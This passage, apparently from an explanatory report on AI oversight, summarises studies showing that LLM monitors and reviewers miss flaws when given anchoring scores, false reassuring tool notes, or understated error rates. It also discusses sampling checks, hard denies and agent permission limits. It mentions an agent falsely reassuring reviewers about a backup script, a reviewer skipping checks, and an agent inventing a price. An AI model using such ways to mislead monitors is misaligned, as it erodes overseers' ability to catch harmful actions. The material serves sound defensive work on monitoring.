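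A monitor that is itself an AI model can also be swayed by what it reads. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, had eight models rate 20 texts from 0 to 5. In one version of the instructions, the researchers told the models that the text was a revision and gave a supposed earlier score, picked at random from below 4. Seven of the eight then gave lower ratings. The drop was 0.71 points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.41 for GPT-4.1, but close to zero for some others. The average drop was smallest for code review, at about 0.05 points, compared with roughly 0.3 for other kinds of text.

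A model can reasonably give some weight to an earlier rating it believes is genuine, but a company might then wrongly count the second rating as an independent check. All the earlier scores were low, so this part of the study can't show whether a high trust score would make a monitor too lenient.

In one test, GPT-4.1 rechecked messages that an older classifier had labeled as complying or not complying with a company's rules. Of the 222 messages with wrong labels, it corrected 22% when it couldn't see the old label and 11% when it could. A second check may therefore catch far fewer mistakes when the checker can see the first answer.

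In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) found that false reassurances misled AI models more than false warnings did. The models checked program code for security flaws, using notes from an analysis tool. Notes falsely stating that the code contained a necessary safety check lowered the share of flaws the models found by up to 19 percentage points, compared with true notes about the same operations. Notes falsely reporting a missing check never significantly lowered accuracy, because the models usually looked for the check and found it.

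An agent's remark that nothing uses the backup script is one such reassuring claim. Like people, the models often seemed to accept these claims without checking them. When Liu and Gao asked one model to verify each claim separately, it refuted 76% of the false ones.

They then added a separate step that verified the notes and showed the model which ones the code contradicted. When the notes contained false reassurances, this step raised the share of flaws that the model found from 54% to 66%. For a second model, the share rose from 78% to 84%, which could be chance. Having a model judge the code before it saw the notes helped much less, adding about five points. Each extra step also takes time and computing power.

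*Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026) reports that the text around a piece of code changed how readily eight models flagged it, so catches and false alarms rose and fell together. In the terms used for human reviewers, the text shifted the models' criterion but not their sensitivity.

Lijo's AI reviewer, which checked far fewer figures after reading an error rate ten times too low, was arguably following its instructions. The instructions counted a full check as 27 minutes and a missed error as 600. At the stated error rate of 3%, skipping the check would lose an average of only 18 minutes (0.03 × 600), so skipping was the right decision if the rate was true. Whenever the reviewer looked at a line that exposed a wrong figure, it corrected the figure.

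Warnings were unreliable. In another 40 trials, Lijo told the reviewer to treat claims about the error rate as unverified. In 26 of them, the reviewer called the figure unverified and then checked nothing. In Kapetanovic and colleagues' study, a warning to disregard earlier ratings prevented a loss of accuracy on the messages but did not help with the scores from 0 to 5. Instructions to treat the tool's notes as unverified also failed in Liu and Gao's follow-up test.

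Leaving the information out is probably safer. Lijo cites work by Alexopoulos and colleagues in which removing misleading descriptions of code changes restored an AI reviewer's ability to find flaws. A company could likewise keep trust scores, earlier verdicts and the agent's reassurances away from its monitor. But in one of Liu and Gao's tests, removing all reassuring notes lowered the share of flaws found by 10 percentage points when the notes were accurate.

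A company can also check the monitor's work by hand. If people examine k randomly chosen actions that the monitor allowed and find no harmful ones, they can be 95% confident that the harmful share of allowed actions is below about 3/k. To show that it is below one in 1,000, they would need about 3,000 checks that find no harm. They would need another 3,000 or so for each kind of action that the company wants to assess separately, and probably a new set when the monitor changes. The people checking must be able to recognise a harmful action, so a company that gives routine checks to a monitor still needs skilled reviewers.

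### Limit what agents may do

The third position is that companies should make agents' mistakes less harmful, so that less depends on anyone noticing them. A company can give an agent access to one project instead of the whole machine, let it read data but not change it, or keep copies of whatever it deletes. Mitchell and colleagues include such limits among their remedies, partly because the limits save reviewers' attention for decisions that need it.

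Claude Code has a related feature called hard denies, which are actions its monitor should never approve, such as sending secrets outside the company, even if the user asks for them. Someone who wants to take one of these actions must leave auto mode or run the command personally. Companies can also add their own rules. Hard denies only work if the monitor detects the action, whereas an agent without a password for the customer database can't delete it even if the monitor misses the command.

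Limits change when a check is worthwhile. In the earlier calculation, a one-minute check saved five minutes on average when an error wasted 10,000 minutes. If the company can undo the error in ten minutes, the same check saves less than a second on average, and the developer can sensibly skip it.

That works only if the company can undo the consequences too. Keeping a copy of the deleted backup script lets the developer restore the script, but not the backups it would have made in the meantime. An alert whenever a nightly backup fails would be more useful here, because it would reveal the mistake by the next morning even if the developer and the monitor had both approved the deletion.

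Limits also make agents less useful. An agent that can't delete files can't clean up a repository, and people who find the limits annoying may loosen them, as many Claude Code users did with their permission rules. Limits don't prevent wrong results from permitted work either. An agent that may only read websites can still invent the youth price of an aquarium pass, so someone has to check the price before buying one.
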